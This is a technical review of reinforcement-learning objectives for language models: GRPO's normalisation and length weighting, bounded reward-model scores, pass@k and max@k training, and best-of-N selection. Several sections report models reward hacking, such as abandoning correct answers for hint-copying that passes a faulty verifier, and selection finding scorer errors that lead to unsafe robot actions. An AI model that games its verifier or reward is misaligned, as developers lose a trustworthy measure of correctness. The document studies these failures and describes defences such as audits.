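By the chain rule, this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative with respect to p is 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

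A small gain in p has a weight of 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. Raising p from 50% to 100% on one prompt then counts 19 times as much as raising it from 1% to 2% on another, compared with 50 times under a plain average. However, the weight is also about 10 when p is 99%, so going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 1% to 2%. A developer might want extra weight on hard problems, but the reason for giving it to nearly solved ones is less clear.

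The weight of 10 requires far more answers than developers usually sample. In a group of eight, neither an advantage nor the average weight on progress can exceed √7, or about 2.65. Averaging σ over the possible numbers of accepted answers gives the weights below. Without the division by σ, the weight in a group of eight would be 0.875 in every row.

| Success rate p | Weight with very large groups | Weight with groups of 8 |
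|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 |

With eight answers, progress on a prompt with a 1% success rate counts 1.4 times as much as progress on one at 50%, instead of five times as much. This is because all eight answers to the 1% prompt are rejected 92% of the time, and a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt at 5% needs 69 answers to get 95% of its large-group update, while one at 50% needs 11. They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong.

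### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO counts every answer equally, so a token in a long answer gets less weight than one in a short answer. If a long answer and a short one are both wrong, they get the same reward, but training lowers the probability of the short one faster, which leaves the long one relatively more likely. Among correct answers, training raises the probability of short ones faster, because each of their tokens gets more credit.

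The plain policy gradient has no such division. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token gets the answer's full advantage, regardless of the answer's length.

Two methods published in 2025 change these weights. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops the division by σ and replaces each answer's length with a constant. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps the division by σ. As Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) explain in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, it divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of each answer's own length. Suppose a group consists of a correct answer with 100 tokens and a wrong one with 1,000, and Dr. GRPO's constant is 1,000. The credit per token, multiplied by 1,000 for readability, is:

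| Method | Token in the correct answer | Token in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +5.00 | −0.50 |
| DAPO | +0.91 | −0.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The learning rate can make up for differences in overall size, so the ratio within each row matters more. Both repairs give the two kinds of token equal weight. The repairs still differ across groups, because DAPO's divisor grows with the amount of text in the group. DAPO gives a token in a group with 8,000 tokens an eighth of the weight of one in a group with 1,000, while Dr. GRPO gives both the same weight.

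DAPO also discards groups in which σ is zero and samples new ones until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so removing them doesn't change the relative weights of the others. It does make the signal steadier, because the number of useful groups no longer varies from batch to batch. If 44% of groups are discarded, as in the Big-Math calculation, the developer has to generate about 1.8 groups for every one used.

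### How much the variants differ in training

The choice between these weights made little difference in a test by Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. Hou trained OLMo-2, a model with 1 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems for 80 steps. Each step used 32 questions with eight answers each. The standard version of GRPO reached 52.6% on held-out questions. Hou then tried four variants with two random seeds each:

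- replacing the answer's length with a constant
- Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by σ
- removing the baseline as well, so that training only reinforces above-average answers
- dividing by the group's mean reward instead of σ

The variants' average scores ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, beating the standard version by 0.3 and 1.8 points. Hou notes that the theory favours this variant, but a lead of that size could easily be due to chance.

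In the same study, getting some groups with both correct and incorrect answers evidently mattered far more than how those groups were weighted. With no worked examples in its prompt, the untrained model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so more than 99% of groups would have contained no correct answer. Three examples raised its success rate to 18.3%.

Bay and Yearick did see the expected difference in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, where GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts and Dr. GRPO stalled. But each simulated prompt had just one parameter of its own. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on easier problems may improve it on hard ones, which could make the relative weighting of prompts less important. Hou's runs were also short, and every variant was still improving when they ended.

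Removing the length bias does not by itself produce answers of a useful length. Nohara and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with DAPO's token average and added length penalties of different strengths. In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the AIME 2024 competition problems, the best penalised version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. This comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because 24.7% is the best score from several penalty strengths. For Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalised version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised one.

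To find out why longer answers could be less accurate, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked the most common one. As answers got longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. Longer reasoning also made the answers vary more from one attempt to the next. A developer who takes a majority vote over many attempts may therefore prefer longer answers on average than one who uses a single attempt.

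The penalty in these runs also weighted prompts differently, multiplying an answer's length by the model's success rate on the problem, with a floor of 1/G. It therefore penalized length mainly on problems the model already solved. This avoids much of the pressure that an ordinary length penalty puts on the model to give up early on hard problems.

### Whether group advantages are biased

Sampling only a few answers also affects the baseline. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, compare each advantage with the one calculated from the true success rate. If that rate is 5%, a correct answer's advantage should be 0.95 before division by σ. But a mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%. The correct answer's advantage is therefore at most 0.875, and it averages about 0.83.

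They prove that in mixed groups, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit on average, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Dividing by σ does not remove the problem. If the true success rate is 5%, a correct answer's advantage after division should be 4.36, but in a group of eight it can be at most 2.65.

Their remedy tracks the model's success rate across batches and adjusts the advantages according to how hard each prompt seems, which strengthens the signal from hard prompts. They report that this improved GRPO and several variants on five maths benchmarks.

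Whether it corrects an error depends on which groups you count. The theorem covers only mixed groups, as Yang and colleagues point out. If the groups with equal rewards count as zero, the average update without division by σ is exactly 7/8 of ∇p at every success rate. The factor is the same for all prompts, so the learning rate can absorb it. Under the plain objective, extra weight on hard prompts is therefore a change of objective, much like the division by σ. That may well be a useful change, and the benchmark results are evidence for it, but they don't show that the original updates were aiming at the wrong target. (Training for the best of several attempts is another way to shift weight towards hard prompts.)

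### Bounding a reward model's scores

The calculations above assume pass/fail rewards. A reward model's scores have no fixed upper limit, so a few overrated answers can dominate training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ways of limiting these scores before PPO uses them. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares an answer's score r with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

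reward = 1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Under PAR, an answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores 3 points higher gets 0.953, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998. The first 3 points add 0.45 and the next 3 add only 0.045, so a model gains little by raising an already high score. PAR still gives a higher score a higher reward, whereas clipping, which DeepMind used on Atari scores, treats everything beyond a limit as equal.

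Developers usually train a reward model so that this same formula, applied to the scores of two answers, predicts how often people prefer the first. The new reward is therefore the predicted probability that a person would prefer the model's answer to the reference answer.

Because PAR's curve is not a straight line, it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always scores 2 points above the reference, while another scores 0 or 6 points above it with equal odds. The second has the higher average score, 3 against 2, but after the transformation it averages 0.75 and the first averages 0.88. This change in ranking makes sense if very high scores are often mistakes by the reward model. If a score of 6 marks an excellent answer, PAR undervalues it.

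Fu and colleagues base the method on two principles, that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. They argue that high scores are more prone to hacking, and that large rewards make it hard to train the critic, the network that predicts returns. They tested the principles by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, to hold conversations. During training they tracked the reward model's score and a win rate. To measure the win rate, they had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the trained model's answers with those from before reinforcement learning.

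Capping the score reduced hacking, as did a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. The win rate went up while the reward model's score went down. A test of the second principle replaced PAR's curve with one that starts flat and then rises abruptly. With this curve, the win rate was lower early in training, and the model hacked the reward later. Curves applied to the difference from a reference answer's score did better than the same curves applied to the raw score, which may start on a flat part of the curve.

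Ordinary PPO led to heavy reward hacking. Subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation did not prevent this, and neither did clipping scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean. In both cases the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate fell. Clipping probably failed because the running mean rises with the model's scores, so the ceiling is never fixed. PAR had the highest win rate at the end of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, it beat the other methods by at least 5 percentage points.

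These results come from one small model, judged by another language model that may have its own biases. Fu and colleagues expect hacking to appear under any of these methods if training goes on long enough. They present PAR as a way to give developers more time to stop training before that happens.

The mathematical support for PAR's sigmoid curve is limited. The proof shows that PAR has the least noise among all rewards whose average equals the sigmoid value. This means that using a probability directly as the reward is less noisy than flipping a coin with that probability to set the reward. The proof doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than another bounded curve, because that curve would have a different average.

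Group normalisation would also undo much of the benefit. If two answers score 3 and 6 points above the reference, PAR gives them rewards of 0.953 and 0.998. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for the original scores. The bound can still help in larger groups, where it stops one extreme score from making the differences between the others negligible. But the weak pressure at high scores, which is central to the method, remains only if the algorithm does not scale small differences back up.

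### What happens to a rare false acceptance

GRPO treats a wrong answer that passes the verifier the same as a correct one. If it is the only accepted answer among eight, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.875 without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Much of this increase is a general change in update size and not specific to hacking, because the division also doubles the advantages in an evenly split group.

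The remaining effect is a shift of weight between prompts. Suppose an exploit passes the verifier and the model tries it in 0.9% of its answers on each of two prompts. On the hard prompt, the model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, so 90% of accepted answers are exploits. On the other, it answers correctly 49.1% of the time, so fewer than 2% of accepted answers are exploits. Dividing by σ raises the weight of the hard prompt relative to the other by a factor of 1.4 with groups of eight and 3.4 with groups of 64, which shifts training toward the prompt where an accepted answer is more likely to be an exploit. Within either prompt, the exploit and the correct answer still have the same advantage.

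The effect also depends on whether the verifier's errors follow a pattern. Hou trained the same 1-billion-parameter model with a verifier that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an accurate verifier produced. When Hou instead rewarded any answer in the required format, the model used the format 97% of the time but achieved only 30% and 16% of that improvement. Random errors mostly add noise because they favour no particular kind of answer, but if a verifier always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it.

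Random verifier errors can cancel most of the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard prompts by dividing by the standard deviation. If the verifier reverses a fraction ε of its verdicts at random, the average reward becomes (1 − 2ε) times the true reward plus ε. Hou argues that GRPO cancels this average effect exactly, because normalisation removes any such scaling and shift. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the individual noisy rewards, which does not shrink by the same factor. With ε = 0.1 and a very large group, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers falls from 2 to 1.6 at p = 50%, and from about 10 to 2.6 at p = 1%. The optimiser can compensate for a loss that is equal on all prompts, but not for a much larger loss on hard ones.

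### Training against a flawed verifier

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* tested GRPO with a verifier error that does follow a pattern. The model had to replace each of six digits with two digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so copying the hint gave a wrong answer that passed the check. The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B on examples of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with five seeds.

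| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |

The verifier rewarded correct and copied answers equally, yet copying almost completely replaced solving. This is partly because policy-gradient training reinforces an answer each time the model samples it, so the more common of two equally rewarded answers tends to gain probability faster. In the paper's simulations of simpler policies, the result also depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. Correctness kept improving when the share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

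This is strong evidence that a model can abandon correct answers while its measured reward rises, but it doesn't test cases where false acceptances are rare, because 39% of answers were already hacks. Dividing by σ also gives a prompt almost the lowest possible weight at a 70% acceptance rate. Hacking still grew in the simulations, which followed the plain gradient of the verifier's reward without dividing by σ, so this kind of collapse doesn't require that division.

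In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how a false acceptance on one prompt affects other prompts. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the total number of errors fixed.

The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem can make that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it can make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

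The table shows how training changed the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was about 0.13 at the start. The figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All 64 problems share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No division by σ, standard learning rate | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| No division by σ, learning rate three times higher | −0.098 | +0.600 |
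| GRPO with groups of 8, divided by σ | −0.103 | +0.663 |

Comparing the first and last rows doesn't establish that dividing by σ causes severe hacking when all problems share an error, because the last row also uses sampled answers, while the first two use the exact average over all 100 possible answers. Dividing by σ also enlarges the updates, and the middle row shows that a higher learning rate alone can produce almost as much hacking. A fair comparison would therefore also have to match the size of the updates.

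The division could also suppress some hacks. On a problem that the model usually gets right, the only rejected answer has an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages the same wrong answer on other problems. The net effect depends on which problems the verifier accepts that answer for and how often the model gives it on those problems.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of normalisation on hacking. Hou varied the normalisation and the verifier separately, and tested different normalisations only with an accurate verifier. A direct test would train the same model against the same flawed verifier with and without division by σ, match the size of the updates, and measure true correctness throughout. It should start with a rare exploit on hard prompts, where the difference should be largest according to the arithmetic.

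Li and colleagues' results suggest first fixing the verifier errors that are shared across problems. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one that was the same for all problems and one that was unique to that problem. At the standard learning rate, true accuracy was 8 points higher with the shared error removed than with the 64 separate ones removed. At the higher learning rate, it was 38 points higher. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, so an error count would not have distinguished them.

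A better weighting formula can't replace such repairs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method using only the verifier's verdicts and the rest of the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on the accepted answers would leave the record unchanged, so any adjustment that helped under one labelling would do harm under the other. The researchers therefore added audits that revealed whether some accepted answers were correct, and used them to push the model away from hacks. When they audited a quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, the model finished with 95.2% of its answers correct instead of 2.2%.

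## Language-model experiments on rewarding the best of several attempts

Someone who can check answers needs only one of them to be right. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests can generate eight programs and keep one that passes. Ordinary training raises the success rate of a single attempt, but several groups have trained models to raise the chance that at least one attempt in a set succeeds.

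### Pass@k and max@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, differentiate this with the chain rule:

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × ∇p

Here ∇p is the ordinary gradient, so training for pass@k changes only how much each prompt counts. The factor (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where a given attempt can affect the result. The table gives the weight on a small gain in p.

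| Success rate p | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.98 | 7.46 | 33.98 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.80 | 3.83 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Under pass@k with k = 8, progress on a prompt with a 10% success rate counts 61 times as much as progress on one at 50%. GRPO's division by σ also gives extra weight to hard prompts, but it gives just as much to nearly solved ones, which get almost none under pass@k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that one method of combining the two, which adjusts GRPO's advantages for pass@k, maximises (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k) when groups are large. With k = 8, this objective gives a prompt at 10% only about eight times as much weight as one at 50%.

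Pass@k also favours variety when the model can't tell which method a problem needs. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%. A model that always uses A solves 60% however many attempts it gets, while one that picks a method at random each time solves 50% with one attempt and 99.6% with eight.

For rewards other than 0 and 1, the equivalent of pass@k is max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers. It takes the maximum over whole answers, not over time steps within an episode. Max@k favours risky strategies, even when their average reward is lower. For example, a strategy that always scores 0.6 has a higher average than one that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, but with eight attempts the risky strategy's expected best score is 0.94, while the safe one's is still 0.6.

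### Crediting individual answers

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, worked out how to divide the credit for pass@k among sampled answers. Their method, PKPO, samples n answers and considers every possible group of k among them. An answer's weight is the fraction of these groups that contain it and also contain a correct answer. If c of the n answers are correct, the weights are

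- k/n for a correct answer
- (k/n) × ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1) for a wrong answer

where ρ(n, c, k) is the probability that k answers drawn from n, of which c are correct, include at least one correct answer. In symbols, it equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

A wrong answer gets credit here for belonging to groups that succeeded without its help. This is right on average but noisy. In their main experiments, Walder and Karkhanis therefore subtracted the best reward that each group would have had without the answer, so an answer earns credit only by raising the group's best reward. With n = 16 and k = 8, the weights are:

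| Correct answers out of 16 | Correct, before subtraction | Wrong, before subtraction | Correct, after subtraction | Wrong, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.062 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.0006 | 0 |

Once half the answers are correct, the prompt has almost no further effect on the model.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with different values of k, using 16 answers per problem and three random seeds. They tested the models on maths, on coding, and on the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. These puzzles were very hard for models of this size. The table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with k = 8.

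| Model and test | Pass@1, k = 1 | Pass@1, k = 8 | Pass@16, k = 1 | Pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, maths | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, maths | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama, puzzles | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

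Rewarding a model for the best of eight attempts (k = 8) at maths and coding problems slightly worsened its performance on single attempts but clearly improved its performance on sets of attempts. Walder and Karkhanis avoided the decline by training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to single attempts (k = 1). The resulting model did as well as an ordinarily trained one on single attempts and better on larger sets.

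On the puzzles, training with k = 8 improved single attempts too, because ordinary training had stalled. Over all of training, the ordinary Gemma model found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% for the k = 8 model. The extra weight on hard prompts can't explain this directly, since neither objective gets a useful signal from a puzzle when every answer fails. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that k = 8 encourages exploration. Ordinary training keeps reinforcing whatever already works, whereas training with k = 8 soon stops doing so, which leaves the model's answers more varied.

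Part of the gain may come from larger updates. When success rates are near zero, k = 8 multiplies every update by almost 8, which resembles raising the learning rate unless the optimiser rescales the update. Running k = 1 with larger updates would show how much of the gain this explains.

### Advantages that are never negative

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, accept that PKPO's update is correct on average but criticise its advantages. An answer can only raise a group's best reward or leave it unchanged, so its advantage is never below zero. Training then reinforces correct answers without directly discouraging wrong ones, and the advantages' positive average adds noise.

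The usual remedy is to subtract the average advantage of the other answers. That would bias the update, because those advantages depend on the answer in question, which was one of their competitors. Takashiro and colleagues remove the answer from these comparisons as well. The resulting advantage has a simple meaning:

(average best reward in groups of k that contain the answer) − (average best reward in groups of k that don't)

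Suppose one of four answers is correct and k = 2. Every pair containing the correct answer succeeds and every other pair fails, so the correct answer's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. Each wrong answer is in three pairs, one of which succeeds. Two of the three pairs without it succeed, so its advantage is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The four advantages add up to zero, as they do for any set of rewards. PKPO would give the correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, up to a common factor.

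On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the new baseline reduced the variance of the updates by an average of 77.4% compared with PKPO. Across five maths benchmarks, it raised average pass@256 by only 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both methods have the same objective, so the same policies are best under each.

### From the mean to the maximum

Some problems need only one excellent solution, such as the fastest program for a particular chip. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem of this kind and then keep its best solution. They don't need the model afterwards, so its average performance is irrelevant. Their objective is

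J = log E[exp(βR)]

R is the reward, E is the average over the model's answers, and β (beta) sets how strongly the objective favours high rewards. J/β approaches the mean reward as β falls to zero and the maximum reward as β grows. In the update, each answer's weight is proportional to exp(βR).

For four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the results are:

| β | Best answer's share of the weight | J/β |
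|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.48 |
| 5 | 98% | 1.73 |

At β = 2, the best answer has a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the other three have a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 each, so the best answer's share of the total is 54.6/76.8, or about 71%. The algorithm compares each answer's share with an equal share of 25%, so the best answer becomes more likely and the other three, at about 10% each, become less likely.

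Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one β for a whole run. A high value can make training unstable early on, when a few answers are far better than the rest. With a low value, the advantages almost vanish later, when improvements are tiny. They therefore set β separately for each group of answers, raising it until the relative entropy between the weights and equal weights, a measure of how uneven the weights are, reaches ln 2. That is as uneven as ignoring half the answers and weighting the other half equally.

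In the four-answer example, this rule gives β ≈ 2.55, and the best answer gets 81% of the weight. If the best answer scored 1.01 instead of 2, β would rise to about 255 and the share would still be 81%. The rule also limits the influence of one exceptional answer in a larger group. If 63 answers score the same and one scores higher, the higher-scoring answer gets about 31% of the weight.

### Discoveries on single problems

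The full method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, at a cost of about $500 per problem. It keeps an archive of earlier solutions for the model to improve on. When choosing which one to start from, it considers the best solution each has led to, not the average.

The table compares its results with the best human result, the best result from another AI system, and the best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model. For the first two mathematical problems and the kernel task, lower numbers are better. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip.

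| Problem | Human | Other AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | none listed | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, fishing net | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
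| Programming contest, production plan | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a record on six of these seven problems. It didn't improve on the best known results in circle packing or on a second kernel task. On the Erdős problem, sampling from the untrained model was enough to beat the earlier AI record.

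Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the TriMul kernel, using their own timing setup:

| Training objective | Starting points | Best runtime, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Archive | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | Archive | 1,484 |
| Mean reward | Archive | 1,986 |
| No training | Archive | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
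| Mean reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Most of the improvement came from building on earlier solutions. Without the archive, the exponential objective hardly helped. With the archive, training on the mean reward improved the runtime by 4%, while the exponential objective with adaptive β improved it by 42%. These figures are the best results of individual runs on one task, so the percentages may not be reliable.

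### Hill Sampling and the case against training

If most of the improvement comes from the archive, training the model may not be worthwhile. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested Hill Sampling, which never updates the model and applies peak-weighting only in choosing which program to keep. Each round, it samples 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far from the model, runs them all, and keeps the best one if it scores at least as well as the current program.

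On the Erdős problem, where lower scores are better, Hill Sampling reached 0.380898 with a 24-billion-parameter model and 0.380882 with gpt-oss-20b. Both results beat that of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. TTT-Discover did better still, at 0.380876, but used a model six times as large as gpt-oss-20b. Hill Sampling also narrowly beat the previous record for packing 26 circles into a square. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, it reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score.

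Beck and colleagues also trained models on these problems with evolution strategies, which add random noise to copies of the model's weights, score each copy, and move the weights towards the copies that scored well. On circle packing, training raised the average score, but the best single score was highest with a learning rate of zero. Neither scoring each copy by the best of its eight answers nor weighting the copies exponentially made training competitive.

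This is good evidence that training can raise the mean without raising the maximum. It is weaker evidence against TTT-Discover, because that method uses policy gradients and training helped it most clearly on a kernel task that Beck and colleagues didn't try. On that task, the untrained version with an archive, which is the closest to Hill Sampling, produced a kernel that was 71% slower than the full method's.

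In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the exponential objective with adaptive β to train only a small model, which suggests changes, while a larger frozen model writes the code. The system beat TTT-Discover on all four tasks tested, but usually with a different large model, GLM-5.2, writing the code. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the code in a packing task, the system scored 83.19, compared with 83.72 for training gpt-oss-120b directly, and adaptation cost about 58% less.

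### When the best score is partly luck

Choosing the highest score also selects for measurement error. If candidates are equally good but their scores include normally distributed random error, the highest-scoring of 16 looks about 1.8 standard deviations better than it is, on average. This rises to about 2.3 standard deviations with 64 candidates and about 4.1 with 25,600. If kernel timing errors have a standard deviation of 20 microseconds, the winner of 16 equally fast kernels appears about 35 microseconds faster than it is.

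Random error of this kind makes selection less useful but not harmful. If the candidates' true quality varies as much as the error does, the best of 16 scores 2.5s above average but is only 1.25s better. Selection lowers true quality only if some kind of answer that is worse than typical is especially likely to get a very high score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but exploits a bug that gives it the top score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts then picks such an answer 1.6% of the time, and choosing from 512 picks one 40% of the time.

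Adaptive β also makes training sensitive to small errors. When a group's answers are equally good, their scores differ only by error, and β rises until those errors determine the weights. In a large group with normally distributed errors, an answer whose score is two standard deviations too high by chance gets about five times the average weight, however small the errors are. Much of this noise should cancel over many groups. But if one style of program produces more variable timings than another, its lucky runs will gain more weight than its unlucky runs lose, and training will favour that style without any real improvement.

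### Selecting harder with a faulty scorer

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stronger selection in simulated robot control. A fixed model proposed N short sequences of actions, a simulator predicted and scored the result of each, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers put errors into the scoring simulator, such as random shifts of 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, then rescored the chosen actions with an accurate simulator. The experiment involved selection only at test time and did not train the model.

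In a task where the robot had to place a frying pan, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as N rose from 5 to 75, while their accurate reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In a task where it had to hand over a soda can, its completion rate fell from 50% to 10%. In a group of tasks near simulated human hands, raising N from 30 to 75 lowered the rate of safe completion from 82% to 70%.

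Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they show the effect strongly. Across all 60 cases and three kinds of error, going from one candidate to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate scorer would have raised it to 49.8%. The share of episodes with a violation improved less, falling from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for an accurate scorer.

The scorer also predicted that some unsafe actions were safe, and searching through more candidates found more of these errors. In one set of decisions, a rule that rejected every action predicted to be unsafe still chose 95 unsafe actions when there were five candidates and 161 when there were 75.

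The robot did somewhat better when it chose at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), than when it always took the top score. The scores were first divided by a fixed scale. When the scoring simulator exaggerated the arm's movements, β = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and reduced violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. A β of 0.5 lost most of the benefit of selection. The best β differed between kinds of error, so a designer would need to know something about the scorer's mistakes to choose it.

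Khattar and colleagues cite earlier evidence of a similar pattern in language models. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used an imperfect reward model to pick the best of N answers, and found that the true quality of the chosen answer first rose with N and then fell.

### What peak-weighting does to an exploit in training

None of the training experiments above used the same flawed scorer to compare hacking under a peak-weighted objective with hacking under mean reward. The formulas suggest some effects, but these remain predictions.

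With pass/fail rewards, training for pass@k raises the weight of prompts where accepted answers are rare, and accepted answers may be most likely to be exploits on these prompts. In the earlier example of an exploit on two prompts, with acceptance rates of 1% and 50%, dividing by σ raised the harder prompt's relative weight by a factor of 3.4 with groups of 64, while pass@8 raises it by a factor of about 120.

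Under the same formula, the pressure to use an exploit more often nearly disappears once the exploit is common. When the verifier accepts half the answers to a prompt, pass@8 is 99.6%, and further increases in the acceptance rate have a weight of only 0.06. Pass@8 training may therefore help a model find exploits on more prompts, but it puts little pressure on the model to use them in every answer. Switching to k = 1 late in training would restore that pressure.

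When rewards are graded, an answer whose reward is too high can also lower the advantages of good answers. Suppose three honest answers score 0, 1 and 2, and an exploit scores 5. Under the mean objective, the answer that scores 2 is average, so its advantage is 0. Under the exponential objective with adaptive β, the exploit gets 80% of the weight and the best honest answer has an advantage of about −0.55, so training makes that answer less likely.

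The damage from an exploit depends on how the model is used after training. If a developer trains a model on one problem and then discards it, an exploit wastes the run, but a careful check of the winning solution can catch it. A model trained for general use will still use the exploits it learned, and nobody checks each of its later answers as carefully.

### Checking the winner

Measuring the winner again removes the luck from its reported score, because the new measurement error didn't affect which attempt won. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues couldn't use the competition's official servers for a chip, they timed their final kernels on it ten times. They did this on three machines for the second kernel task, and a different kernel was fastest on each. None was significantly faster than the best human entry, so they did not claim a discovery.

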